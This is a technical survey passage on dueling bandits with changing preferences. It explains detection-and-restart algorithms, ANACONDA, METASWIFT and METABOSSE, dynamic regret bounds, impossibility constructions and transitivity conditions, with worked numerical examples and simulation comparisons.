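Under strong regret, a learner that has settled on one arm has to use some rounds for tests to notice a change. Monitored Dueling Bandits, the second algorithm by Kolpaczki and colleagues, tests all K(K−1)/2 pairs in turn on a fixed schedule that takes up a set share of rounds. In the remaining rounds, which are the majority, it runs any existing algorithm for fixed preferences. For each pair, it keeps the last w test results, called a detection window, and compares the number of wins in the older and newer halves. If they differ by more than a threshold, it discards everything and restarts.

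Suppose there are five arms, ten stretches and a million rounds, and at least one entry of the matrix changes by 0.6 at every switch. The recommended settings then use about 9% of rounds for tests, with a window of a little over 400 results per pair and a threshold of about 60 wins. Once results from after a change of 0.6 fill the newer half of a window, the two halves differ by about 125 wins on average, far more than chance would normally produce. But filling all the windows takes about 45,000 rounds, and the proof requires every stretch to last at least twice that long.

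If d is the smallest such change, the regret of Monitored Dueling Bandits is of order

(K/d) √(MT log(dT/(KM))),

plus whatever the inner algorithm would have lost if somebody had restarted it at exactly the right moments. To choose the settings, the learner has to know T, M and d. Small changes are expensive to detect because the window length is proportional to 1/d². The method also restarts after any change it detects, even one between two arms that are far from the best.

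DETECT, the third algorithm, runs an inner algorithm for a fixed warm-up period and takes its best guess at the Condorcet winner. It then duels that arm against each of the others in turn, with one detection window per opponent, until a window signals a change and the whole process restarts. If the guess is right, these duels add no weak regret. DETECT needs only K − 1 windows, and it ignores changes that do not involve the suspected winner. It will normally detect when that arm loses its place, because the arm's chance of beating the new winner must then fall by at least 2g, from at least 1/2 + g to at most 1/2 − g.

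The regret of DETECT is of order KM log T/d*², plus the inner algorithm's regret during the warm-up periods and a penalty for wrong guesses. Each switch is measured by the largest change in the old winner's chances against any other arm, and d* is the smallest of these values across all switches. To keep the penalty down to M log T, the warm-up has to be long enough for the inner algorithm to find the winner almost every time. With Beat the Winner as the inner algorithm, the paper's formula gives a warm-up of about 137,000 rounds for ten arms, a gap of 0.1 and a run of a million rounds. With Winner Stays, the algorithm by Chen and Frazier, the corresponding warm-up is longer than the entire run for any realistic T, so the logarithmic bound is of no practical use.

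The table lists the information each algorithm needs in advance. S and M both count stretches. The bounds leave out constants, and those for DEX3.S also leave out logarithms.

| Algorithm | Regret | Bound | Must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEX3.S | strong | √(SKT) | T, S |
| DEX3.S | strong | S√(KT) | T |
| DEX3.S | strong | V_T^(1/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3) | T, V_T |
| Beat the Winner Reset | weak | KM log(K+T)/g² | g |
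| Monitored Dueling Bandits | strong | (K/d)√(MT log(dT/(KM))) + inner algorithm | T, M, d |
| DETECT | weak | KM log T/d*² + M log T + inner algorithm | T, d*, g |

Kleine Buening and Saha criticized both papers for using pessimistic measures of change and for tuning that requires knowing the number of changes. The second criticism does not apply to Beat the Winner Reset, but its tuning requires the smallest future gap, which is hardly easier to know than the number of future changes.

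The detection methods also depend heavily on the assumption that preferences stay constant between switches. Their false-alarm calculations treat all the results in a window as independent draws with the same probability, unless a switch has occurred. If a user's taste shifts slightly with every film shown, preferences are never constant, and showing films to test for a change also changes the user's taste.

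### Logarithmic bounds and a square-root lower bound

Kolpaczki and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm there is an environment where its expected weak regret is at least √(TM(K−1))/48, which is of order √(KMT). This seems to contradict their own bounds for Beat the Winner Reset and DETECT, which grow only logarithmically in T, and also Chen and Frazier's constant bound for fixed preferences, since the lower bound still holds when M = 1.

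The two kinds of result describe different situations. The logarithmic bounds hold the gap fixed while T grows. In the lower bound, the adversary knows T and picks a gap that shrinks as T grows:

ε = (1/12) √(M(K−1)/T).

With K = 10, M = 5 and T = 100,000, this gap is about 0.0018. Telling two arms apart would take on the order of 320,000 duels, more than the whole run. The lower bound on regret is about 44, while an algorithm that never finds the winner has a regret of at most 177, because each round adds at most 0.0018.

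Substituting this gap into the upper bound for Beat the Winner Reset turns the factor 1/g² into 144T/(M(K−1)). The bound then exceeds 3,000T, which every algorithm satisfies, so it doesn't contradict the lower bound. The logarithmic bound is more useful than the square-root bound when the user has clear preferences and the run is long enough. If the gaps may be arbitrarily small, no algorithm can guarantee better than square-root regret.

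### Simulations

Saha and Gupta tested DEX3.S on random preference matrices, averaging over 10 runs. In one experiment, with K = 10 and S = 10, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the entries at evenly spaced times. The dynamic regret of DEX3.S grew like √T, as the theory predicts. For long runs it was slightly lower than that of DEX3.P and REX3, which have guarantees only against a fixed arm. In another experiment they spread a total variation of 10 randomly over the rounds. Regret grew like T^(2/3), and REX3 again came close to DEX3.S.

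These experiments support the predicted growth rates, but they give little evidence that the new weight update is necessary. Shifts of about 0.05 often don't change which arm is best, so an algorithm that adapts slowly loses little, and the β term may already help DEX3.P recover.

Kolpaczki and colleagues used much larger changes. They generated 500 random problems for each scenario, mostly with 5 or 10 arms and up to a million rounds. The stretches between switches all had the same length, and in each one the Condorcet winner beat its closest rival with probability 0.6 and the other arms with random probabilities between 0.6 and 1. The winner changed at every switch, and at least one of the old winner's probabilities of beating another arm changed by 0.6.

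In the weak-regret experiments, Beat the Winner Reset and DETECT, with Winner Stays inside it, both had lower regret than the original Beat the Winner. The regret of Beat the Winner jumped at each switch, and the jumps grew over the run, as its ever-rising target would suggest. The new algorithms showed no such increase.

Monitored Dueling Bandits had lower strong regret than both DEX3.S and a version of Winner Stays designed for strong regret. But the comparison favored Monitored Dueling Bandits, because the changes were large and evenly spaced and its settings used the true values of M and d. DEX3.S is designed for arbitrary sequences of preferences and does not exploit periods when preferences stay constant.

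The 2024 version varied the gaps and the sizes of the changes. DETECT's regret fell sharply as the changes became larger. The size of the changes did not affect Beat the Winner Reset, which did better as the gaps grew.

Kolpaczki and colleagues also tested Beat the Winner Reset with the wrong value of g. They tried true gaps and estimates between 0.025 and 0.25, with 100 random problems for each combination. Estimates of 0.05 and 0.075 beat the original algorithm, which needs no such value, at every true gap tested. When the true gap was at least 0.1, estimates between 0.1 and 0.2 did even better.

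Underestimating the gap is safe in theory, because the bound still holds with the estimate in place of g, though a smaller estimate makes it weaker. In the simulations, regret was lowest when the estimate was slightly too high. This is probably because a higher estimate shortens matches, which lets the new favorite take over sooner, but Kolpaczki and colleagues have no proof that overestimating helps.

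## Unknown changes, and which changes can be ignored, 2022 to 2023

Most of the first dynamic regret bounds counted harmless changes, and most of the algorithms had to be given the amount of change in advance. In late 2022 Kleine Buening and Saha published ANACONDA, which addresses both problems. A few months later Suk and Agarwal proved that no algorithm can ignore every harmless change in general, but found conditions on the preferences under which one can.

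### Which changes matter

Kleine Buening and Saha illustrate the first problem with three arms. Arm 1 beats each of the others with probability 0.55 in every round. Arm 2 always beats arm 3 in odd rounds and always loses to it in even rounds. Over 100,000 rounds the preference matrix changes 99,999 times, and the total variation is also 99,999 because one entry alternates between 0 and 1. A bound of order √(S_P·KT) is then about 173,000. But arm 1's probability of beating either other arm is only 0.05 above one half, so regret cannot exceed 5,000, and a learner that has found arm 1 can keep dueling it against itself without adding regret.

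They therefore proposed measures that look only at the Condorcet winner c_t. The number of winner switches is

S_CW = Σ_{t=2}^{T} 1[c_t ≠ c_{t−1}],

and the Condorcet winner variation counts only changes in the current winner's own chances:

V_CW = Σ_{t=2}^{T} max_a |P_t(c_t,a) − P_{t−1}(c_t,a)|.

Both are zero in the example. In general S_CW is at most S_P, and V_CW is at most V_T.

Even a change of winner may be harmless. If the comedy and the thriller are almost equally popular and swap places every day, S_CW keeps rising, but a learner that stays with either film loses very little. Suk and Kpotufe (2022), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, introduced a stricter measure for ordinary bandits, the number of significant shifts, and Kleine Buening and Saha adapted it to duels. An arm a has significant regret on the rounds from s₁ to s₂ if

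Σ_{t=s₁}^{s₂} δ_t(c_t,a) ≥ √(K(s₂ − s₁)).

An arm is safe as long as it has had no significant regret on any interval since the last significant shift. The next significant shift happens in the first round when no arm is safe. S_sig is the number of significant shifts.

The threshold is roughly the worst-case regret of a good algorithm over the same number of rounds with fixed preferences, so staying with a safe arm is roughly no worse than learning from scratch. With ten arms, an arm with regret of 0.1 per round reaches the threshold after 1,000 rounds. If the thriller overtakes the comedy by 0.1 for 500 rounds and then falls back, S_CW rises by 2 but the comedy stays safe. An arm that remains the winner has no regret, so a significant shift requires at least one winner switch, and S_sig never exceeds S_CW.

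Researchers on ordinary bandits had recently learned to handle an unknown number of changes. Suk and Kpotufe credit Peter Auer and co-authors, in work from 2018 and 2019, with the first such procedure to achieve optimal regret. In *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazic (2022) then obtained a regret bound of order √(K(S+1)T), up to logarithms, where S counts only changes of the best arm. ANACONDA extends these ideas to dueling bandits.

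### How ANACONDA works

The algorithm divides the run into episodes and keeps two lists. The active list contains the arms it is currently dueling, and the good list contains the arms that have survived the whole episode so far. Both start with all K arms. It then repeats these steps:

1. **Duel.** It picks both arms independently and uniformly at random from the active list.
2. **Estimate.** For every ordered pair (a,b), it sets the estimated gap δ̂_t(a,b) to A_t² − 1/2 if it showed a on the left and b on the right and a won, and to −1/2 otherwise. A_t is the number of active arms.
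3. **Eliminate.** It drops arm a if, over some interval of n rounds, the estimated gaps of some arm b over a add up to more than C log(T) · max(K√n, K²), where C is a constant.
4. **Replay.** At random times it puts all K arms back on the active list for a limited period.
5. **Restart.** When the good list is empty, it starts a new episode and forgets everything.

The estimate in step 2 again uses importance weighting. With ten active arms, the ordered pair (a, b) comes up about once in 100 rounds, so each win by a is multiplied by 100. If a beats b 60% of the time, the estimate averages 0.01 × 0.6 × 100 − 0.5 = 0.1, which is the true gap. If either arm is inactive, the estimate is −1/2, the lowest value a gap can take, so an inactive arm cannot cause another arm's elimination.

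These estimates are so noisy that chance alone can move their sum by about K√n over n rounds, which is why the threshold in step 3 has that form. If we ignore C and the logarithm, detecting a gap of 0.1 among ten arms takes about 10,000 rounds.

Replays are necessary because preferences may shift in favor of an arm that the algorithm has already eliminated. At the start of an episode, it tosses a biased coin for every later round and every possible replay length m = 2, 4, 8 and so on. A replay of length m starts s rounds into the episode with probability

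1/√(ms).

If several coins succeed in the same round, the longest replay runs. It interrupts whatever was running, which later resumes with its own saved active list. One replay can interrupt another. Arms that lose during a replay leave its active list and can also leave the good list on the same evidence, but a replay never returns an arm to the good list.

Short replays are more frequent than long ones, which limits the total regret from replays. At 10,000 rounds into an episode, a replay of 64 rounds starts with probability 1/800 and one of 1,024 rounds with probability 1/3,200. In the first n rounds of an episode, the expected number of replays of length m is about 2√(n/m). While the winner stays the same, each one adds regret of order K√m, because the elimination rule removes poor arms. The replays of each length therefore add regret of order K√n in total. There are about log T lengths,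 so all the replays together add about as much regret as learning the preferences once, up to logarithmic factors.

The schedule must also catch changes in time. Kleine Buening and Saha call a segment of n rounds bad for an arm if the winner stays the same throughout and the arm loses to it by more than about K√n in total. A replay that starts in the first half of the segment and runs for at least n rounds will, with high probability, eliminate the arm. If a bad segment of 8,192 rounds starts 32,768 rounds into an episode, the chance that a replay of exactly that length starts in the first half is about 22%, and longer replays improve the odds. The algorithm may miss one bad segment, but it is unlikely to miss many for the same arm. The proof shows that, with high probability, the arm leaves the good list before its regret grows much beyond K times the square root of the elapsed time.

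### Static regret as a stand-in

To find poor arms, the algorithm would ideally add up each arm's losses to the current winner, Σ_t δ_t(c_t,a). It cannot do so because it does not know who the winner is or when the winner changes. Instead it estimates

max_b Σ_{t=s₁}^{s₂} δ_t(b,a)

for every interval from s₁ to s₂. This is the arm's static regret against the best fixed rival on that interval. Between two winner switches, the winner is itself a fixed rival. Checking all intervals therefore includes the ones on which a comparison with a fixed arm measures dynamic regret, even though the algorithm does not know which ones they are.

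The substitute works only if the current winner is taking part in the duels. Suppose the algorithm eliminates the comedy early in an episode and the comedy later becomes the favorite. The thriller may still beat every other active film, so it looks like the best option until a replay brings the comedy back. With high probability, a replay that begins after the switch will keep the comedy until the next switch, but one that began earlier may have already dropped it, and then the algorithm needs another replay. Much of the proof deals with this second case.

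Algorithms for ordinary bandits have an easier task because they can compare every arm with one that has remained good throughout the episode, and then separately bound how far that arm falls short of the best one. The two differences add up because payouts are numbers, but gaps between dueling arms need not add up. Kleine Buening and Saha point out that an arm can even beat every arm except the winner by a large margin and still lose badly to the winner.

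If one arm remains the winner throughout an episode, no rival has a positive gap over it, so with high probability it stays on the good list. An empty list therefore means that the winner has changed at least once, so the algorithm restarts at most once per winner switch. It ignores changes between arms that are both far from the top.

### What the guarantee is worth

Kleine Buening and Saha prove that ANACONDA's dynamic regret is at most

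c · log³(T) · K√((S_CW + 1)T)

for some constant c. The algorithm needs to know T but not S_CW. Saha and Gupta's lower bound applies here too, because the winner changes at every switch in their construction. It is of order √(K·S_CW·T), so the new bound has the best possible dependence on S_CW and T, up to logarithms, but may be too large by a factor of √K.

For ten arms, 100,000 rounds and four winner switches, that factor brings ANACONDA's bound, K√((S_CW + 1)T), to about 7,070, compared with about 2,240 for DEX3.S when the number of switches is known and 5,000 when it is unknown. In general, if S = S_CW + 1 is the number of stretches between winner switches, ANACONDA's bound K√(ST) is smaller than the untuned DEX3.S bound S√(KT) only when there are more stretches than arms.

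The log³(T) term is also large, about 1,500 at 100,000 rounds. Even if c were 1, the full bound for ten arms and four switches would fall below the maximum possible regret only after nearly a trillion rounds. The bound for DEX3.S with a known number of switches does so within a million rounds. ANACONDA may do much better than its worst-case bound, but the theorem is mainly about growth rates.

The proof also assumes that preferences drift independently of what the algorithm shows. It takes the bad segments as given and then calculates the chance that the random replays hit them. If the replays affect preferences, the segments depend on the coin tosses that schedule the replays, and this calculation no longer works. For example, a user might quickly tire of comedies but miss them when none appear. After the algorithm eliminates the only comedy, it becomes the user's favorite. A replay with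 ten films then includes it in about one duel in five, the user tires of it again, and it loses. The replay therefore detects no problem, even though the comedy would have beaten the films the learner chose in all the rounds between replays.

### A safe arm that no algorithm can find

Kleine Buening and Saha could replace S_CW with the smaller number S_sig only by making further assumptions about preferences. They left open whether those assumptions were necessary. Suk and Agarwal showed that they were, using three arms and two matrices. The first is P⁺, where ε is a positive number smaller than 1/√T:

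| P⁺ | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 + ε | 1 |
| Arm 2 | 1/2 − ε | 1/2 | 1/2 + ε |
| Arm 3 | 0 | 1/2 − ε | 1/2 |

The second matrix, P⁻, is the same with arms 1 and 3 swapped. Before the first round, the environment tosses a fair coin for each round to choose its matrix.

Arm 2 is always in the middle and loses to the current winner by only ε. Over 10,000 rounds with ε = 0.005, its total regret is 50, below the threshold of √(3 × 10,000), or about 173. It is therefore safe for the whole run, and there are no significant shifts. Arms 1 and 3 take turns as the winner, and the other always loses to it, so each has an average regret of 1/4 per round.

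The learner cannot detect any of this, because every duel has even odds on average, whichever pair it shows. Arm 1 beats arm 2 with probability 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε, equally often, which averages to 1/2. The same holds for arms 2 and 3. Arm 1 beats arm 3 with probability 1 or 0, which also averages to 1/2. Earlier duels don't help either, since the coin tosses for different rounds are independent.

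A learner that happened to always show arm 2 would do well, so the proof needs a second environment in which arms 2 and 3 swap roles, making arm 3 the safe one. The duels still look like fair coin tosses, so the learner behaves the same way, on average, as in the first environment.

Over T rounds the learner fills 2T places in duels. Strong regret averages over the two places in each duel, so each time the learner picks an arm that isn't safe, the expected regret grows by 1/8. Let x be the expected number of places that the learner gives to arm 2. The expected regret is then at least (2T − x)/8 in the first environment, where only arm 2 is safe, and at least x/8 in the second, where arm 2 isn't safe. These bounds add up to T/4, so the expected regret is at least T/8 in at least one environment, which is 1,250 for 10,000 rounds.

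In the earlier example with two arms and a coin toss, low regret was impossible for any sequence of choices fixed in advance. Here one such sequence has low regret, but the learner can't find it because its only feedback is comparisons. If the arms had numerical payouts, arm 2 would stay close to the best payout while the other two alternated between the best and a much lower one, so the learner could soon identify arm 2 by its higher average.

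The result is consistent with ANACONDA's bound because the winner changes in about half of all rounds, which puts K√(S_CW·T) far above the maximum regret. But the result rules out any general guarantee that regret will be low whenever significant shifts are rare. This limit applies even when the learner has no influence on preferences, since the environment fixes the whole sequence of preferences in advance.

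### Two conditions on preferences

The assumptions that Kleine Buening and Saha used are old ones in the theory of dueling bandits. Both require that in each round the arms have a ranking. For any three arms with a ranked above b and b above c:

- strong stochastic transitivity (SST) means that δ_t(a,c) ≥ max{δ_t(a,b), δ_t(b,c)};
- the stochastic triangle inequality (STI) means that δ_t(a,c) ≤ δ_t(a,b) + δ_t(b,c).

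Suk and Agarwal's definition of STI has δ_t(a,c) in place of the last term. This is a misprint, because the inequality would then always hold.

SST requires the gap between two arms to be at least as large as the gap between either of them and any arm ranked between them. STI requires it to be no larger than the sum of those two intermediate gaps. In the film table, the intermediate gaps are 0.05 and 0.40, so the comedy's gap over the documentary would have to be at least 0.40 to satisfy SST and at most 0.45 to satisfy STI. It is 0.20, so the table satisfies STI but not SST.

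Both conditions hold if every film has a score and the chance of winning is a logistic function of the difference in scores. The scores and the ranking can change in every round. Kleine Buening and Saha say that both conditions hold for any increasing, symmetric function, but STI can fail if the function gets steeper as the difference grows. For example, if a difference of 1 gives a gap of 0.05 and a difference of 2 gives a gap of 0.30, then three films with scores of 0, 1 and 2 violate STI, because 0.30 is more than 0.05 + 0.05.

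The matrices P⁺ and P⁻ satisfy SST but break STI. In P⁺, arm 1 has a gap of 1/2 over arm 3, while the two intermediate gaps add up to only 2ε. Suk and Agarwal also describe the opposite case, which satisfies STI but breaks SST. Arms 2 and 3 take turns beating each other with certainty, and both always beat arm 1 by ε. Arm 1 is the safe arm even though it comes last in every round. If ε is small enough, the learner would need more than T rounds to detect the slight bias in arm 1's duels. Even if the learner detected it, the bias would make arm 1 look worse than the others. Neither condition is therefore enough on its own.

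Together, they allow the learner to replace the changing winner with a fixed safe arm. For the winner c_t and any arms a and b,

δ_t(c_t,a) ≤ 2δ_t(c_t,b) + δ_t(b,a).

If b ranks above a, the inequality follows from STI. If a ranks above b, then by SST the winner's gap over b is at least as large as both its gap over a and a's gap over b, which implies the inequality. Now let b be the safe arm. Its losses to the winner are small by definition, so an arm can have large regret only if it also loses to the safe arm. The safe arm stays the same between two significant shifts, however often the winner changes, so it can serve as the fixed rival in ANACONDA's tests. In P⁺ the inequality fails because arm 3 loses to the winner by 1/2 but to the safe arm by only ε.

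### METASWIFT

Under both conditions, ANACONDA's regret is of order K√(S_sig·T) up to logarithmic factors. ANACONDA is inefficient because it estimates the gap for every pair of arms. Suk and Agarwal reduced the factor K to √K with a new algorithm, METASWIFT.

METASWIFT always shows one arm, the candidate, and draws its opponent at random from the active list. With ten active arms, each faces the candidate about once in ten rounds. This makes the estimates less noisy and lowers the threshold for acting on them from about K√n to about √(Kn). Ignoring constants and logarithms, detecting a gap of 0.1 among ten arms takes 1,000 rounds instead of 10,000.

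Older algorithms for fixed preferences also used a candidate. One of them, Interleaved Filtering, replaces its candidate when another arm beats it. These methods work out a rough ranking and avoid spending many duels on low-ranked arms. If the ranking keeps changing in harmless ways, this could go on forever. METASWIFT therefore does not try to rank the arms. It compares each arm with the whole sequence of past candidates and applies two rules:

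- it drops arm a from the active list if the candidates' estimated gaps over a add up to more than the threshold on some interval;
- it makes arm a the new candidate if a's estimated gaps over the candidates add up to more than the threshold on some interval ending in the current round.

The sequence of candidates may include several arms, but the algorithm has a record of each one and showed it while it was the candidate, so it can estimate the sum directly. Replays and restarts work as in ANACONDA, with the same probabilities.

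The proof applies the inequality above twice and splits the regret into three parts. The safe arm's losses to the winner are small by definition. The opponents' losses to the candidate are limited by the first rule. The candidate's losses to the safe arm are the hardest part, because the two may rarely meet in a duel, so the proof combines the second rule, the replays and both conditions on preferences. The total is at most a constant times

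log³(T) · √(K(S_sig + 1)T).

In Saha and Gupta's lower-bound construction, the number of significant shifts is proportional to the number of stretches, so this rate is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

A bound on significant shifts also gives a bound for slow drift. Suppose n rounds pass between two significant shifts. Every arm had significant regret in that period, including the arm that is the winner at the end. That arm was therefore behind the winner of some earlier round by at least about √(K/n), and has since caught up. Under SST and STI, this change adds an amount of the same order to the total variation V_CW. If all T/n periods have the same length, V_CW is at least about (T/n)√(K/n), which limits how short the periods can be. Adding up regret of √(Kn) for each period gives a total of order (K·V_CW)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

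The table shows the bounds for both algorithms, without constants and logarithms. Neither algorithm needs to know S_CW, S_sig or V_CW.

| Algorithm | Bound | Requires SST and STI |
|---|---|---|
| ANACONDA | K√((S_CW + 1)T) | no |
| ANACONDA | K√((S_sig + 1)T) | yes |
| ANACONDA | V_CW^(1/3) (KT)^(2/3) + K√T | yes |
| METASWIFT | √(K(S_sig + 1)T) | yes |
| METASWIFT | (K·V_CW)^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √(KT) | yes |

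### Simulations and the remaining factor of √K

Suk and Agarwal compared the two algorithms with Interleaved Filtering and with a learner that chose pairs at random. They used ten arms and 50,000 rounds, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The best arm beat the second best with probability 2/3 and the third best with probability 4/5, in a model that satisfies both SST and STI. They shuffled the ranking at random at each change.

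| | No changes | Four changes |
|---|---|---|
| METASWIFT | 3,048 | 3,346 |
| ANACONDA | 4,863 | 5,331 |
| Interleaved Filtering | 140 | 14,142 |
| Random pairs | 18,688 | 18,684 |

Four preference changes raised the regret of the two adaptive algorithms by only about 10%, while the regret of Interleaved Filtering rose about a hundredfold. When preferences did not change, however, METASWIFT had about 22 times as much regret as Interleaved Filtering. ANACONDA's regret was about 1.6 times METASWIFT's in both settings, which is less than the factor of √10 (about 3.2) between their regret bounds.

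Suk and Agarwal tuned every algorithm on environments of the same type, with between 0 and 1,000 changes, so the results don't show how well the algorithms work with untuned constants. They also did not include DEX3.S, and comparing against it would have shown whether eliminating and replaying arms is better than EXP3-style weights.

If preferences have a Condorcet winner but violate SST or STI, ANACONDA's regret bound of K√(S_CW·T) still applies. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (Suk and Agarwal, 2024) explains that it is unclear whether the factor K is necessary. For fixed preferences with a Condorcet winner, the only known methods that reach √(KT) regret use sparring between EXP3-type algorithms. ANACONDA and METASWIFT instead rely on eliminating arms, and nobody has found a way to combine the two approaches. The 2024 paper makes some progress by assuming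 a condition weaker than SST and STI together.

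## Drift without a Condorcet winner and drift in a reward model, 2022 to 2026

Nearly all guarantees for tracking a moving best option assume that every round has a Condorcet winner. If preferences can form cycles, a learner can track the Borda winner instead, which always exists. Another approach rules out cycles by giving each option a score and letting only the scores drift. This suits problems with too many options for a preference matrix, such as choosing between answers written by a language model.

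### Tracking the Borda winner

Let B_t(a) be arm a's average chance of winning against all K arms in round t, including an even contest with itself. Including that contest shrinks every difference between scores by a factor of (K − 1)/K but doesn't change the order of the arms. If k_t is the Borda winner in round t, Borda dynamic regret is

Σ_t [B_t(k_t) − (B_t(a_t) + B_t(b_t))/2].

The 2022 conference version of the paper by Saha and Gupta contains the first bound on this quantity, which is of order

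S_B^(1/6) K^(−1/3) T^(5/6) + S_B^(1/2) K^(1/3) T^(2/3),

where S_B is the number of stretches between changes of the Borda winner. The learner has to know S_B in advance. For ten arms, a million rounds and five stretches, the formula gives about 109,000, out of a possible 900,000.

Suk and Agarwal improved on this in their 2024 paper on weighted Borda scores, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. Their bound is of order (SK)^(1/3) T^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors, or about 36,800 in the same example. The algorithm does not need to know S, which counts only the phases between significant changes.

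The definition of a significant change is the same as for Condorcet winners, except that an arm must build up Borda regret of K^(1/3) n^(2/3) over n rounds rather than √(Kn). With ten arms, an arm whose score is 0.1 below the winner's reaches this threshold after 10,000 rounds, whereas a Condorcet gap of the same size takes 1,000.

### Why the new rate is the best possible

With fixed preferences, the worst-case Borda regret over n rounds is of order K^(1/3) n^(2/3), because the learner must keep showing bad arms to measure the good ones. To extend this to changing preferences, an adversary can divide the run into S equal phases and pick a new winner at random for each. What the learner finds out in one phase does not help in the next, so the regret adds up to

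S · K^(1/3) (T/S)^(2/3) = (SK)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

For ten arms and a million rounds, one long phase gives a regret of about 21,500. Eight phases of 125,000 rounds give about 5,400 each, or 43,100 in total, so the regret doubles when there are eight times as many phases.

The same construction gives a lower bound in terms of total variation. In each phase the winner's advantage is about ε = (SK/T)^(1/3), so S phases use about Sε of the variation budget V_T. The budget therefore allows about V_T^(3/4) (T/K)^(1/4) phases. Substituting this for S gives regret of order V_T^(1/4) K^(1/4) T^(3/4), and Suk and Agarwal's algorithm matches this rate too. For Condorcet winners, the best possible rate is V_T^(1/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3), which grows more slowly with T.

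### Why no transitivity condition is necessary

Under the Condorcet benchmark, no algorithm can exploit a small number of significant shifts unless preferences satisfy conditions such as SST and STI. The Borda result needs no such condition because differences between Borda scores are additive, like differences between rewards in ordinary bandits. The learner can therefore judge every arm against a safe one, as it would in that setting.

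The earlier impossibility example, in which a coin toss chooses between the matrices P⁺ and P⁻, shows the difference. Arm 2 was safe in that example because it lost to each round's Condorcet winner by only a tiny ε. But its Borda score is always 1/2 and the current winner's is about 2/3, so its Borda regret is about 1/6 per round. The other two arms have the same regret on average. Every arm crosses the Borda threshold after roughly 650 rounds, so the number of significant changes and the bound both grow linearly in T. No algorithm can avoid linear regret here, because the coin tosses are unpredictable.

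### An algorithm that never fully eliminates an arm

Suk and Agarwal's algorithm, METABOSSE, has the same episodes, random replays and restarts as ANACONDA, but it still shows bad arms some of the time because it needs them to measure the Borda scores of the good ones.

METABOSSE therefore picks from the surviving arms most of the time, but with a small probability it picks from all K. The ideal probability depends on how long preferences will stay stable, which is unknown, so the algorithm sets the probability based on the number of rounds since the episode began. Each replay starts its own schedule.

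Replays are also rarer than in ANACONDA. A replay of length m starts s rounds into an episode with probability

1/(m^(1/3) s^(2/3)).

In the first n rounds this produces about 3(n/m)^(1/3) replays of length m. Each adds regret of order K^(1/3) m^(2/3), so replays of that length add about 3K^(1/3) (nm)^(1/3) in total. Since m is at most about n, this total is at most of order K^(1/3) n^(2/3), the regret from learning the preferences once.

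The algorithm with this guarantee uses a number of operations that grows like KT², compared with KT for the earlier algorithm by Saha and Gupta. It is an open question whether an adaptive algorithm with optimal regret can be faster.

### Weighted Borda scores

A Borda score gives every opponent the same weight. Suk and Agarwal generalize it by allowing any set of weights w that add up to 1:

B_t(a,w) = Σ_b w(b) P_t(a,b).

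Equal weights give the ordinary Borda score. If all the weight is on the Condorcet winner c_t, an arm's score is its chance of beating c_t. The winner itself scores 1/2, and every other arm falls short of that by

1/2 − P_t(a,c_t) = P_t(c_t,a) − 1/2 = δ_t(c_t,a),

which is its Condorcet regret. In the film table, putting all the weight on the comedy gives scores of 0.50 for the comedy, 0.45 for the thriller and 0.30 for the documentary. The shortfalls of 0, 0.05 and 0.20 are the gaps from before.

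This rewrites Condorcet regret in terms of additive scores, so much of the analysis for ordinary bandits applies. However, the right weights depend on which arm is the Condorcet winner, which is unknown, and they change whenever the winner does.

Without further assumptions, no algorithm can do well for all weights, even if it knows the whole matrix. In the film table, the thriller is best under equal weights, where showing the comedy adds about 0.033 to the regret, and the comedy is best under the Condorcet weights, where showing the thriller adds 0.05. Any mixture the learner shows therefore has regret of at least 0.02 per round under one of these two sets of weights. Suk and Agarwal use a similar matrix to prove that every algorithm has regret of at least T/45 for some choice of weights.

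They avoid this conflict with a general identifiability condition (GIC). In every round there must be one arm that does at least as well as any other arm against every opponent:

P_t(c_t,b) ≥ P_t(a,b) for all arms a and b.

The same arm is then best under any weights. The film table violates the condition because the thriller beats the documentary more often than the comedy does. It would satisfy the condition if the thriller beat the documentary at most 70% of the time. GIC is weaker than SST because it does not restrict how the losing arms compare with one another, so they may even form a cycle. GIC neither implies STI nor follows from it.

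The learner still has to find the winner without knowing the weights, so METABOSSE tracks K sets of scores, one for each arm as the sole opponent. This is enough because regret is linear in the weights, so it is always highest when all the weight is on a single arm.

### When the new Condorcet rate is better

Under GIC, METABOSSE's Condorcet regret is of order

K^(2/3) T^(2/3) S_approx^(1/3)

up to logarithms, where S_approx counts phases with an approximate winner. An arm is an approximate winner if its chance of beating each opponent stays within a tolerance of the true winner's chance. The tolerance n rounds into a phase is (K²/n)^(1/3), and a new phase begins when no arm has met the requirement in every round so far.

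With ten arms, the tolerance is about 0.46 after 1,000 rounds and 0.10 after 100,000. If two films keep trading first place but their chances of beating any given opponent differ by at most 0.05, the swaps do not start a new phase for 800,000 rounds. But a single round with a large deviation can end a phase, even if it adds almost nothing to total regret.

ANACONDA's bound is K√(ST), where S is the number of stretches between winner switches. The new rate is lower when

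K ≥ √T · S_approx / S^(3/2).

The table compares the two for ten arms, a million rounds and five approximate-winner phases, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The largest possible regret is 500,000.

| Stretches between winner switches | ANACONDA | METABOSSE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22,400 | 79,400 |
| 63 | 79,400 | 79,400 |
| 1,000 | 316,000 | 79,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 79,400 |

If each winner switch is a real change, ANACONDA has the better bound unless there are very many arms (447 or more in this example). METABOSSE has the better bound if most switches are between nearly equal arms.

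Suk and Agarwal also prove a bound of order K^(1/2) V_T^(1/4) T^(3/4) + K^(2/3) T^(2/3) for slow drift. Earlier adaptive bounds in terms of total variation required both SST and STI.

The factor K^(2/3) is unavoidable for an algorithm that must do well under every choice of weights. Suk and Agarwal prove this with a problem in which the best arm's advantage, of size ε, appears only in its duels with one particular bad arm. The learner has about K²/4 pairs to check, and each takes about 1/ε² duels that include a bad arm, so the search adds regret of order K²/ε². A learner that skips the search instead incurs regret of εT. These amounts are equal when ε = (K²/T)^(1/3), which gives K^(2/3) T^(2/3).

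That argument does not apply to a learner that minimizes only Condorcet regret. With fixed preferences, such a learner can reach √(KT) regret by sparring, so a faster rate may be possible under GIC. Suk and Agarwal leave open whether it is, and how to track a von Neumann winner that changes over time.

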